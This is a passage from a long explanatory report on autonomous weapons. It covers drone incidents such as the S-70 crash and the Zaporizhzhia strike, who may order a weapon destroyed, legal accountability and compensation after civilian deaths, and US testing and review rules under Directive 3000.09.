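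It is also unclear how much the S-70 was doing by itself. Its designers intend it to fly both independently and alongside crewed aircraft. An aviation expert told the BBC that the Su-57 may have been relaying signals from a ground station, which would be consistent with a remotely operated flight. None of the accounts shows that the S-70 was choosing its own targets.

If the aim was to keep the drone out of Ukrainian hands, it failed. Ukraine's military intelligence identified the wreck as the fourth prototype and published a list of 30 foreign components found inside. The crash site was about 20 km from the front line. If the drone was flying at 250 metres per second, which is only a guess, it would have covered that distance in 80 seconds. The latest-moment formula applies to a front line as well as to a town, and at that speed the order would have come more than a minute too late.

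Preventing capture is a much weaker reason to drop a 20-tonne aircraft on a town than preventing deaths is. A commander may not know how much an enemy would learn from the wreck, but usually knows whether people live below. Designers can make the choice easier by building weapons that erase their software and encryption keys on command, or when they lose contact over enemy territory. This would protect some of the most valuable secrets without hurting anybody, though it would not hide the shape of the airframe.

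### Who gives the order

At a launch site, the safety officer's job is to protect the public, while other people are responsible for the success of the launch. That separation would help with weapons too, because an operator who has spent hours on a mission may be reluctant to destroy the weapon, and a commander who needs it for an attack may be even more reluctant. But a separate officer needs the same information as the operator and a termination control that works independently, or involving the officer will only add delay when time is short.

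Public accounts of the real cases give little guidance. The Air Force's statement on the 2009 Reaper does not identify who ordered the fighter to act, and its report on the 2025 Reaper does not identify who ordered the demolition. In the S-70 case, the order reportedly came from Russian flight controllers after the pilot had tried to regain control. If so, the person who could fire was waiting for someone else's decision while the drone flew towards the front.

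Who may give an order should probably depend on how much harm a mistaken order would do. An operator should be able to order a hold, make the armament safe or send the weapon home without asking anyone. The operator should also be able to terminate the flight alone when the predicted impact point reaches a line drawn by the commander, because drawing the line in effect gave that order in advance. If there is no line, a commander who knows what is on the ground should decide. An operator who cannot reach the commander needs to know in advance what to do at the last moment when a decision can still take effect, so that the lack of a reply does not settle the matter by default.

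Shooting the weapon down should normally need the approval of whoever controls the airspace, since a missile fired at it may hit the wrong aircraft. Staff can ask for that approval early and make it conditional, for example "fire if it is still heading for the town at 12 km". Demolition on the ground is rarely as urgent. A bomb disposal specialist should decide whether anyone may approach the weapon, and the commander should ask what evidence the team can save before it sets the charges.

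A termination command also needs protection from the enemy, who could use a stolen code to destroy every weapon that accepts it. Encryption largely prevents this and adds little delay. Requiring two people to enter codes also protects against a rogue insider, but it may take 20 or 30 seconds and fails if one of them is away from the console. That delay is acceptable when a drone is four minutes from a town but far too long when it is about to hit a ship.

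## What follows when an autonomous weapon kills civilians

When an autonomous weapon kills civilians, the force that launched it should, within hours, stop using that type of weapon, get help to the victims and preserve the evidence. Nobody can find the cause if troops have already burned the wreckage. Finding the cause usually takes weeks or months, and deciding who was responsible and paying the families can take years. Commanders should return the weapon to use only after somebody has shown that the same thing is unlikely to happen again.

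### The first hours

A suspension should cover every weapon that shares the suspected part. Faulty target-recognition software could affect other makers' models too, whereas a badly made wire may affect only one batch. At first nobody knows the cause, so it makes sense to suspend widely and return weapons to service as investigators rule causes out. Israel's military suspended its attack drones in September 2026 after one killed two Israeli soldiers, before it knew why the drone had exploded.

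Switching off a weapon completely is harder to justify when it is protecting people. If a ship's automatic gun has hit a fishing boat, switching the gun off may leave the ship's crew exposed to missiles. The captain could instead require approval for each shot at anything slower than, say, 100 metres per second. That would protect boats without slowing the response to a missile.

The launching force can halt other attacks near the victims so that ambulances can get through, even if it is far away or at war with the victims' country. It can also report where unexploded warheads may lie.

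Some of the evidence comes from the wreckage, nearby security cameras and witnesses. The launching force holds the rest, including the commander's order, the limits on the attack, the software version and the weapon's logs. It should also save a recording of the operator's screen. If the display was wrong, the weapon's log may contain correct data that the operator never saw, and an investigator with only the log would blame the operator unfairly.

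Somebody outside the unit should copy the records before anyone restarts the equipment, because a restart can overwrite logs. They should also record how far off each clock is. Accounts of the USS Chancellorsville accident disagree about the warning, and clocks a few seconds apart could have added to the confusion.

### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

Ukrainian officials say a Russian drone that picked its own target killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, in southeastern Ukraine, in July 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, Russian operators launched about six small fixed-wing drones towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line. The drones had no radio link to their operators. One missed the station, hit the wall of a block of flats and exploded near people sheltering beside it. Three of them died of their injuries: Tetiana Bubynets,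 a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48.

Reports from that day confirm the deaths but don't confirm that the drone was operating autonomously. Irtafax's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви* reported one dead and ten injured by the evening, while prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station* reported two dead and nine injured. The second report also says the drone landed on the grounds of the petrol station and damaged cars, rather than hitting a wall. Drones had been attacking the city's petrol stations since the morning, so early reports may have mixed up several strikes.

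The claim that the drone chose its own target became widely known through a New York Times investigation in late August. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, relied on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. In their account, people programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and it stayed on course by comparing its camera view with stored pictures of the terrain. Near the station, its software searched for a kind of object it had been trained to recognise, most likely propane tanks, and steered towards one.

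Many outlets repeated the story, including The Insider in *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) and Ruberry (2026) in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. They relied on the Times, so their agreement adds no evidence. Other sources provide a little. On 7 July, the day after the strike, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry said that Russia had begun adding AI to Molniya drones, the cheap type used in the attack, according to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *Russian drone tracked moving car on Kharkiv road* reports that Ukraine first shot down an AI-equipped Molniya over the city two days later. These sources are also Ukrainian, and Yildirim (2026) notes in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* that Russian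 authorities have not publicly acknowledged the incident.

The parts of the story are not equally well supported:

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Some Molniya drones carried an Nvidia minicomputer | Times reporters photographed two, and Nvidia confirmed the model | Strong |
| The drone that killed the three carried one | Ukrainian investigators say they examined its wreckage | Fairly strong |
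| Nobody could steer it after launch | No antennas, and no radio signals from the group | Fairly strong |
| It chose its own target | Officials say they read the target types in its code | Depends on the officials |
| It was aiming at propane tanks | Its training, and the station it was approaching | Inferred |

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the fatal drone. The two minicomputers that reporters photographed came from other drones. Radio silence by itself is also weak evidence of autonomy, because a drone on a fibre-optic cable sends no radio signals, and one flying to stored coordinates needs no link. The camera, the computer and the list of target types together make autonomy likely, but outside experts would need to confirm it by examining the code, which nobody appears to have published.

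Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the Times that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Her claim covers only Russian drones, so the case may not be the first worldwide.

Investigators were lucky that the minicomputer was not encrypted. A drone that only holds a lock on a target a person has chosen can have the same body, camera and computer as one that chooses its own targets, so the software may be the only way to tell them apart. Erasing a weapon's software to keep it from an enemy is often sensible, but it would also erase this evidence. The launching force could keep a sealed copy of what it loaded, but it is unlikely to hand that copy over to an enemy's investigators.

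### Was it a malfunction?

The drone missed, but no public evidence shows that any part of it failed. It may have had no way to detect a wall between it and its target. In that case it worked as designed, and another drone would probably do the same on that approach. A failed camera or a loose wing would be a malfunction. Investigators could look for broken parts, then simulate the approach with the same software. If the simulated drone hits the wall every time, the design is to blame.

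The answer affects how much the people who launched the drone could have foreseen. Even a careful commander may not foresee a rare fault, but would expect some misses if the miss rate were known. Suppose tests had shown that one drone in five misses its target badly. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of six drones will miss badly is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. A commander who sends six of them into a city should therefore expect at least one bad miss.

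It is also doubtful that a hit would have been better. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia has been testing these drones on civilian objects such as petrol pumps and propane tanks, as well as on military recruitment centres. An explosion among propane tanks could have killed more than three people. If the officials are right about the target, the order to attack a petrol station was the main cause of the deaths, and better steering would not have made that order lawful.

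The lack of a link made matters worse, because nobody could have called the drone off after launch. At 25 metres per second, which is only a guess, it would have needed more than nine minutes to cover 14 km. A station that was empty at launch could have been full of cars by the time the drone arrived.

### Who can answer in law

Ukrainian authorities opened a criminal case over the 6 July attacks for violations of the laws and customs of war involving intentional killing, according to Irtafax. *Russia has attacked Zaporizhzhia with KAB bombs*, The Public's report on a later strike on the city, cites Article 438, part 2, of Ukraine's criminal code as the relevant law. No suspect in the petrol station case appears to have been publicly named.

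When a drone has no pilot, it is harder to identify a suspect. In Kherson, where Russian forces hunt civilians with drones, prosecutors have named ten Russian servicemen as suspects in their absence, according to UNN's *Prosecutor General*. In Zaporizhzhia, they would have to look for whoever programmed the drone, launched it or ordered the attack. Suspects are sometimes much more senior. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, named General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's general staff, as a suspect four days after a huge attack on Kyiv that it alleges he personally commanded.

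A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no soldier picked the individual target. A claimant has to show that the attack broke the law of war, for example because the force aimed at a civilian object or failed to take feasible precautions. Civilian deaths alone don't prove this, since some attacks that kill civilians are lawful. But the claimant usually doesn't have to prove that any particular person had criminal intent, so the case against the state is often the easiest to make. Finding a court to hear it is harder, because the International Court of Justice needs both states' consent in some form and national courts generally refuse suits against foreign states. Ukrainian families can file with the Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023, but the register only records claims and doesn't pay them.

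To convict a commander of a war crime for the attack itself, prosecutors normally have to show that the commander meant to hit civilians or knew that the harm would be clearly excessive. With an autonomous weapon, the commander more often knew only that something might go wrong. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded troops besieging Sarajevo. The International Criminal Court's statute generally requires more, usually awareness that the result will follow in the ordinary course of events. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. That rule covers crimes by a launch crew, but it fits badly when the crew did nothing criminal, because a drone cannot commit a crime.

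Prosecutors have to show that the operator knew the target was civilian and had a working way to stop the attack. National military law may also punish carelessness, which is easier to prove. Nobody could intervene after the Zaporizhzhia drone was launched, so any case has to concern what people did beforehand.

**The designer or maker.** A designer could face criminal charges for knowingly helping with an unlawful attack, but a civil suit over a defective product is more likely. The victim's family has to show that a defect in the product caused the death, which may be difficult when dozens of firms build a system. In *Nejad v. United States* (C.D. Cal.), families suing over Iran Air flight 655, which the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, named 12 defence contractors as defendants.

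Nvidia seems fairly distant from the deaths in the Zaporizhzhia case. It sells the minicomputer to students and start-ups from $249 and says it does not sell it in Russia, though resellers do. It told Gizmodo that it cannot track products after sale but will act if it finds a customer breaking export controls. Whoever trained the software to recognise propane tanks contributed much more directly. If that person knew the drones would look for those tanks at city petrol stations, the training could be evidence of intent.

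### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers and campaigners argue that autonomous weapons will kill people unlawfully with nobody to hold responsible. Robert Sparrow set out the best-known version of this argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considers a weapon that learns and makes choices its programmers cannot predict. The programmers may have warned the buyer about this risk. The commander did not choose the target, so Sparrow thinks it unfair to blame the commander. He considers it pointless to blame the machine because it cannot suffer punishment. Sparrow holds that war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes, and concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

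*Mind the Gap* (2015), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argues that there may be no one to convict when an autonomous weapon kills civilians, because criminal law requires a guilty mind and the people around the weapon may all lack one. Victims could in theory sue, but governments and their contractors have strong immunities, and victims are often poor and far from the court. The report calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

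In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics of these weapons compare the machine with an ideal soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly, when real soldiers in combat often do neither. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller answer Sparrow directly in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They argue that what matters most is whether the weapon distributes the risks of war fairly, and that the public has a duty to regulate how companies design and build it. They think a death for which nobody is to blame doesn't make the weapon wrong to use, just as a fatal collapse doesn't make it wrong to build bridges if the engineers met a sound standard.

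An invented case helps test these arguments. An automatic gun guards a harbour, and its operator has six seconds to cancel each attack. The software wrongly classifies a fishing boat as an attack boat. The fishing boat is moving at 4 knots, but a fault makes the display show 40, the speed of a vessel tracked earlier. The operator lets the attack go ahead, and four people die.

The operator almost certainly committed no crime. The only evidence available within six seconds was wrong, and asking a lookout would have taken ten. As described, nobody else seems to have committed a crime either, so Human Rights Watch is right that there might be no conviction. But Heller's comparison is also fair. A human gunner who read "40 knots" from the same display might well have fired, and a court would probably call that an honest mistake, so the faulty display would create the accountability gap with or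 without an autonomous gun.

Small changes to the facts alter the answer:

| Added fact (invented) | Who should answer |
|---|---|
| Nobody knew of the fault, and good tests would have missed it | The state, by compensating the families |
| The maker had three reports of the fault and told nobody | The maker |
| The commander had read a warning about the display and still relied on a six-second veto | The commander |
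| A lookout had just told the operator that it was a fishing boat | The operator |

Sparrow's argument therefore seems too strong. Often somebody did make a blameworthy choice before the weapon fired, and investigators need records of who knew what in order to find that choice. The argument is even weaker for Zaporizhzhia because, if the Ukrainian account is right, people chose a petrol station as the target and trained the software to look for propane tanks.

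The replies do not cover a harder case, in which several people were each a little careless but probably none was careless enough for a criminal court. Suppose the maker was a month late with a correction, the testers skipped one kind of display fault, and the commander set the window at six seconds without asking how long a check takes. This happens with ordinary weapons too, but a human gunner's misreading affects one gun, while the same error in software may be present in a thousand guns before anybody notices. Fewer people then make the decisions that matter, and they make them further from the deaths, where it is hardest to hold them criminally responsible. That is a good reason to give these people clear duties in advance, though it does not by itself justify a ban.

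Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In a 2019 paper, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the system and its builders. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

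The harbour operator would be easy to blame, because the log would show that a trained person had six seconds to cancel the attack and did nothing. The officer directing the Patriot batteries near Karbala in 2003 was in a similar position when an Army board recommended a reprimand. To avoid blaming the operator unfairly, investigators could show a replay of the faulty display to ten other trained operators with the same time limit. If nine of them let the attack go ahead, punishing the harbour operator would prevent very little. The test would also have to include attacks that operators should allow, or the ten would guess its purpose.

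Elish's point can be taken too far, since operators sometimes are at fault. The unit that shot down Flight PS752 fired without the required permission. Holding its operator responsible for that doesn't rule out blaming his superiors for leaving a misaligned launcher beside an open airport.

### After the Vincennes

Relatives of some of those killed on Iran Air flight 655 sued the United States for negligence and the makers of the Aegis combat system, used by the ship that shot the plane down, for defective design. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

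The government first argued that courts should not judge a military operation. The judges rejected this, pointing out that in 1900 the Supreme Court had ordered the Navy to return two fishing boats it had seized from enemy civilians. But nobody can sue the US government without its consent. Congress gave that consent for many negligence claims in the Federal Tort Claims Act, except for claims "arising out of combatant activities" in time of war. The families pointed out that Congress had never declared war on Iran. The court held that significant fighting was enough for the exception to apply, regardless of whether the crew had acted "wisely or foolishly". The exception would have covered even a deliberate attack on the airliner, if its purpose was to further military aims or defend lives.

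The judges thought Congress likely had three reasons for the exception. It did not want fear of lawsuits to make troops too cautious in battle. It saw little sense in compensating a few victims of negligence when so many innocent people are harmed on purpose in war. And few Americans would want to punish troops for harm they caused while defending themselves.

The worry about caution makes some sense for a captain with four minutes to decide, but much less for the manufacturer, which had years of peacetime to consider the altitude indicator that its own engineer had proposed in the 1970s. The court nevertheless protected the makers too, reasoning that forces in combat owe no duty of care to the people they fire at, and that suits against weapon makers would indirectly create such a duty.

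The United States eventually paid the victims' families, although an American court had ruled that they had no claim of their own. They got the money because Iran had sued at the International Court of Justice in 1989 and could drop its case in exchange. The two governments settled in 1996, almost eight years after the shoot-down. The settlement provided $61.8 million for the families of 248 Iranian victims, at $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not. The United States expressed regret but did not admit legal liability, and it disciplined nobody on the ship.

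### When a contractor can still be sued

American law now protects military contractors less than it seemed to after *Koohi*. Weapon makers' main defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court case about a Marine pilot who drowned because he could not open his helicopter's escape hatch. Under *Boyle*, a maker is not liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker warned the government of any dangers the maker knew about but the government did not.

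Some lower courts later extended this protection to nearly everything contractors did under military command in a war zone. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that in April 2026 in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. A Taliban operative working for the contractor Fluor had built a bomb at an American base in Afghanistan and badly injured a soldier, Winston Hencely, who confronted him. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise the man as its contract required. The court held, by six votes to three, that Hencely could sue because the government had neither ordered nor authorised what Fluor did.

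Oddly, the two decisions seem to give victims' relatives a better case if an autonomous weapon malfunctions than if it works as approved and mistakes its target, though the loss is the same. If a drone kills a family because its software departed from the approved design, the maker broke its instructions and has a weaker defence. If the drone worked as approved but mistook the family's lorry for a rocket launcher, the maker can say that it delivered what the government ordered.

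Software that learns from examples makes this harder to apply. Suppose a contract requires the software to identify 95% of vehicles correctly. The maker could argue that every error falls within the permitted 5%. The family could reply that an accuracy target is not a precise specification, since it leaves the maker to decide which vehicles the software gets wrong. No court appears to have settled this question.

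Hencely was also an American soldier injured by a contractor's employee, not a foreign civilian fired on by US forces. A court could still treat an attack as the military's own decision and dismiss the case, as in *Koohi*. The three dissenting judges wanted to bar even Hencely's suit because they thought it would lead courts to judge how the government fights. Congress could restore the wider protection or narrow it further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026).

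### After Flight PS752

In April 2023 an Iranian military court sentenced ten soldiers over the shooting down of Flight PS752. The commander of the air defence unit received 13 years in prison, and the other nine received between one and three years. Relatives of the victims called the trial a sham that spared senior officials. Without a public record of the evidence, outsiders cannot judge whether the commander deserved most of the blame or was blamed for failures he had little control over.

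Iran also offered $150,000 for each victim, but many families refused and sued in Canada. Canadian law normally protects foreign states from such suits, except those the government has listed as supporters of terrorism. In 2021 an Ontario judge found that the missiles were probably fired deliberately and that this was an act of terrorism. The court later awarded C$107 million to the families of six victims, though they may struggle to collect it from Iran. The finding of intent is weaker than a judgment usually is, because Iran did not defend the case and the Canadian government's own team had found no evidence of premeditation. Immunity rules can also distort the account of an accident, since these families could sue only by arguing that it was terrorism.

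In 2024 another Ontario judge held Ukraine International Airlines fully liable because it had not shown that it properly assessed the risk of flying that night. The ruling may be legally correct, but it means that an airline whose own crew died in the attack is easier to collect from than the state that fired the missiles.

Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took Iran to the International Court of Justice in 2023 for failing to investigate and prosecute properly, and brought a separate complaint to the UN's civil aviation agency. After the Vincennes, this kind of case between governments finally led to a payment.

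### Paying the families

Both cases suggest that payment should not wait for proof of blame. The launching state could pay a fixed sum within weeks to the family of anyone its weapon wrongly kills, whatever the cause. The families of the four people in the fishing boat suffer the same loss whether the fault was in the software or the display, so this would close much of the responsibility gap for them.

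The main objection to quick payments is that a government could use them to buy silence. It should therefore not ask families to give up other claims in return for the first payment, and it should continue the investigation regardless. Payments can also be too small to give a state much financial reason to fix a fault. At $150,000 a death, a fault that kills ten civilians costs the state $1.5 million, far less than one that destroys a $23.6 million aircraft.

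None of this helps when the state denies involvement, as the families in Zaporizhzhia may find. A victim's own government can compensate the family first and try to recover the money later, so that at least the family doesn't have to wait for it.

### Returning the weapon to use

How much testing a repaired weapon needs depends heavily on whether investigators found the cause of the fault. Suppose the fault appears once in 1,000 flights, nobody knows why, and the weapon makes 100 flights without trouble after a repair. That is almost no evidence that the repair worked, because an unrepaired weapon would pass the same test 90% of the time. It would take about 3,000 clean flights to reduce that chance to 5%.

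If investigators can recreate the conditions that caused the fault, they need far fewer tests. Suppose the old software hits the wall in half of all simulated approaches to a station behind an apartment building. It would have only about one chance in 1,000 of completing ten such approaches without hitting the wall, so ten clean runs are strong evidence that the new software is better. Wreckage and logs help investigators recreate those conditions, so they are worth preserving apart from any question of blame. The tests should also include other obstacles, such as cranes, because software corrected for one wall may still hit them.

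If the cause is unknown, or is a design flaw that nobody can fix, a commander may still be able to use the weapon within narrower limits, such as over open sea, where a miss is unlikely to hurt anyone. If the cause was a bad order, testing the weapon will not help, and commanders need new rules on targets before they use it again.

Somebody who neither built the weapon nor needs it for an upcoming operation should decide whether to return it to use. That person should write down what the investigators found, what has changed and which risks remain, and send this to every unit with the same software. A proposed US repository of incidents could help spread these warnings. If the weapon killed civilians again, the people who had received the document could not claim that they did not know about the risks.

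## Rules for testing, supervising and stopping autonomous weapons

Before an autonomous weapon enters service, or returns to it after an accident, somebody has to decide whether it is lawful and reliable and whether its operator can stop it. A treaty requires many countries to check that their new weapons are lawful, but most of the detailed rules on testing and supervision are national policies, which each government can rewrite or waive. The best-known policy, US Directive 3000.09, was overdue for revision at the end of 2026. Congress and the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) talks were also working on new rules.

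### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects the victims of war, requires each member state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The state must do this when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon.

Reviewers can judge a rifle mostly by the injuries it causes and how accurately a soldier can aim it, but whether they should approve an autonomous weapon depends on what its software attacks and where. Suppose a drone mistakes a tractor for a military vehicle once in 1,000 sightings over desert, but once in 20 over farmland. A reviewer could approve it for the desert only. To decide this, the reviewer needs the target profile from the designers and an error rate for each setting from the testers. The commander then has to keep the drone out of farmland. The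 operator has no part in the review but should know the conditions of the approval.

Article 36 binds more than 170 states, including Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the Protocol. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires legal reviews anyway, including for modified weapons. But each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and no outside body checks the result.

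A review would probably not have prevented the Patriot shoot-downs or the loss of Flight PS752. Both weapons were ordinary air defence systems, and reviewers consider how troops are meant to use a weapon, not problems such as missing identification codes or a misaligned launcher. The case is less clear for Patriot's broad description of an anti-radiation missile, because a reviewer could have asked what else would fit it.

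An honest review might have made a difference in Zaporizhzhia. If the Ukrainian account is right, the drone's software was searching for propane tanks at a city petrol station, so it would attack civilian objects in normal use. But the government responsible for the attack would also have conducted the review.

Reviews are also getting faster. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a Pentagon release reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, describes a recent Pentagon memo on counter-drone weapons. The memo generally limits legal reviews to 10 days, starting when the lawyers have the information they need. It also tells the services not to repeat a safety review for the same weapon, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone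 guidance*, reports a corrected version in November, apparently of the same memo.

Ten days may be enough if good test results already exist. The rule on refusals is less sensible. Officials who refuse permission to use a counter-drone weapon must document their reasons and send them to a task force, but the release mentions no such duty for officials who approve one. This makes approval the easier choice. Requiring written reasons for both decisions would take little effort and would help investigators later.

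### Human judgement and training

The US military must follow Defense Department Directive 3000.09, but the directive is internal policy rather than law, so the department can change it without Congress. It doesn't cover unarmed vehicles, so it wouldn't apply to the target drone that hit the USS Chancellorsville, or to the Navy's test boats if they were unarmed.

The Directive requires designers to build weapons that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify a level, so it would be hard to show that anyone had broken this rule. The related duties are easier to check. The services must certify that operators have been trained in what the weapon can do, and must keep reviewing that training so that crews and commanders understand the weapon's limits. Commanders may use a weapon only in ways that fit its design, testing and approval.

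In 2003, nine years before the first version of the Directive, the Army taught its Patriot crews to trust the software. The Directive's training requirement might have helped the crew that shot down the Tornado, but only if the training had covered airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

The USS Gettysburg is a more worrying case because it shot down a friendly jet almost two years after the Directive's current text took effect. That text requires weapons to give operators "transparent feedback on system status", yet the new watch team did not know that the identification system was malfunctioning. The rule also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which the cruiser's missiles probably are. Because the Directive already required something very close to what the crew needed, checking that the identification system worked at the start of each watch would probably have helped more than stronger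 wording.

### Testing

The Directive requires testers to look for unanticipated behaviour in realistic tests and to test again when the software changes. For weapons that need senior approval, testers must also show that programmers can quickly correct unintended behaviour. After a weapon is fielded, the service that owns it must watch for changes in its surroundings that require new tests.

Realistic tests can easily miss rare mistakes. In 2003 Patriot shot down about one friendly flight in 20,000. To be 95% confident that a system does better than that, testers would need about 60,000 friendly flights in a row without a mistake. That is about 44 days of flights at the rate flown over Iraq, far more than anyone could stage on a test range. Testers could run the software on recorded radar data with no launchers connected. This would show when the software mislabels aircraft, but not how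 a frightened crew would respond.

Tests also achieve nothing unless somebody acts on the results, which nobody did with Patriot's identification equipment.

Recent evidence suggests that the Pentagon has too few people to do this work. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how the GAO, Congress's auditor, surveyed officials on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, which is partly good news because it means the teams had looked for risks. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's guidelines for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

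Those guidelines come from a 2021 memo and aren't binding. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. But the Directive requires monitoring as a condition of fielding any autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, so "don't know" would not be an acceptable answer then. In 2023, the division that teaches staff about the guidelines had permission to hire 10 people, and by February 2026 it had filled three of the posts.

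The Pentagon's operational testing office found the problems with the Army's IVAS goggles. This year's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### Ending an attack or asking the operator

Under the Directive, a weapon that cannot finish an attack within the intended limits must break it off or request input from the operator. Designers have to build this in, commanders have to set limits clear enough to program, and operators have to be ready to respond to requests.

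This rule implies that a weapon should break off its attack if the operator does not answer. Suppose a drone leaves its permitted area 30 seconds before impact and asks for instructions, but the operator needs 40 seconds to check. The drone may not continue without an answer, so it has to break off.

The rule also helps with Just Security's hypothetical swarm, which should arguably break off or request human approval before pursuing single tanks from a scattered formation. An explicit definition would be better, since the designers have to program the swarm's response long before the attack.

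However, the rule works only if the weapon can detect that something is wrong. It would not have saved the Tornado, because Patriot's software classified the jet as a missile and detected no problem that would prompt a request for operator input. A similar Russian rule might not have helped in Zaporizhzhia either, since a drone that cannot detect a wall will not break off its attack to avoid one.

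Stopping an attack still leaves the weapon in the air. The Directive does not specify who may destroy a weapon that no longer responds to commands, or how far from a town they must do it. Safety rules for a particular weapon or test range may cover this. A general duty to settle both points before launch would fill the gap, and the practice at rocket launch sites is already a model for this.

### Senior review and waivers

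Many new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those of an approved one.

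Some important groups of weapons are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against urgent or mass attacks, as long as they target objects rather than people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, with the same limit on targets
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as some jammers.

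Patriot and the Gettysburg's missiles seem to fall under these exemptions, so the best-documented American friendly-fire cases involve weapons that would not need the senior review. There is a reasonable case for exempting them, since forces under missile attack need such weapons and have used them for decades, and the testing rules would still apply. But the record suggests that senior officials should at least review how these weapons identify friendly forces, because Patriot and the Gettysburg both failed to do so.

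The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review and its approval requirements in cases of "urgent military need". The duties on testing, legal review and lawful use still apply, but without the senior review there is no senior check that anyone has carried them out.

AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists a provision that would require the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver, with the reasons, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver will last. This would be useful because, as DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes, the department has disclosed little about how it applies the Directive or to which weapons. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the review has stopped or changed a weapon.

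### The overdue revision

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the Directive, and ordered yearly reviews after that. No revised text appears to be public as of early December 2026. The department may have finished one without publishing it, as it did with its new targeting doctrine in April. According to NDTV, that doctrine says future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them.

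The memorandum gives only a rough idea of what the revision will contain. It requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. This requirement would support keeping a stop control. But it does not repeat the Directive's phrase about human judgement. The memorandum also tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", without specifying which ones.

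A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that weakening the safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian deaths. He asked whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has staff who analyse civilian harm, and whether the department briefs allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. He wanted answers by 26 June, but no reply appears to be public.

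His most original point is that an enemy could cause an accident on purpose. For example, an enemy that wanted a host country to expel American forces might feed false signals to an American drone so that it hits a village near a US base. Good average test results offer little protection against this, because the enemy chooses a time and place where the weapon is most likely to fail.

Gallego also criticised the 90-day deadline for rewriting the policy. The effect on safety depends on what the new text removes, and a quick rewrite isn't dangerous in itself. His argument about enemies is therefore a better reason to keep the rule on realistic testing than to object to the timetable.

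### Two proposals in Congress

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons in its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets policy and spending limits for the US military. The rules would write much of the Directive into law, so defence secretaries could no longer drop those parts on their own authority. The committee also wants the military to "maximize uses" of these technologies, the Arms Control Association reports. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the committee sent the draft to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9.

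Representatives from both parties introduced H.R. 9729, the Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act, in July. The bill's main requirements, described in Small Wars Journal, would supplement the Directive.

| | Senate committee's draft | H.R. 9729 |
|---|---|---|
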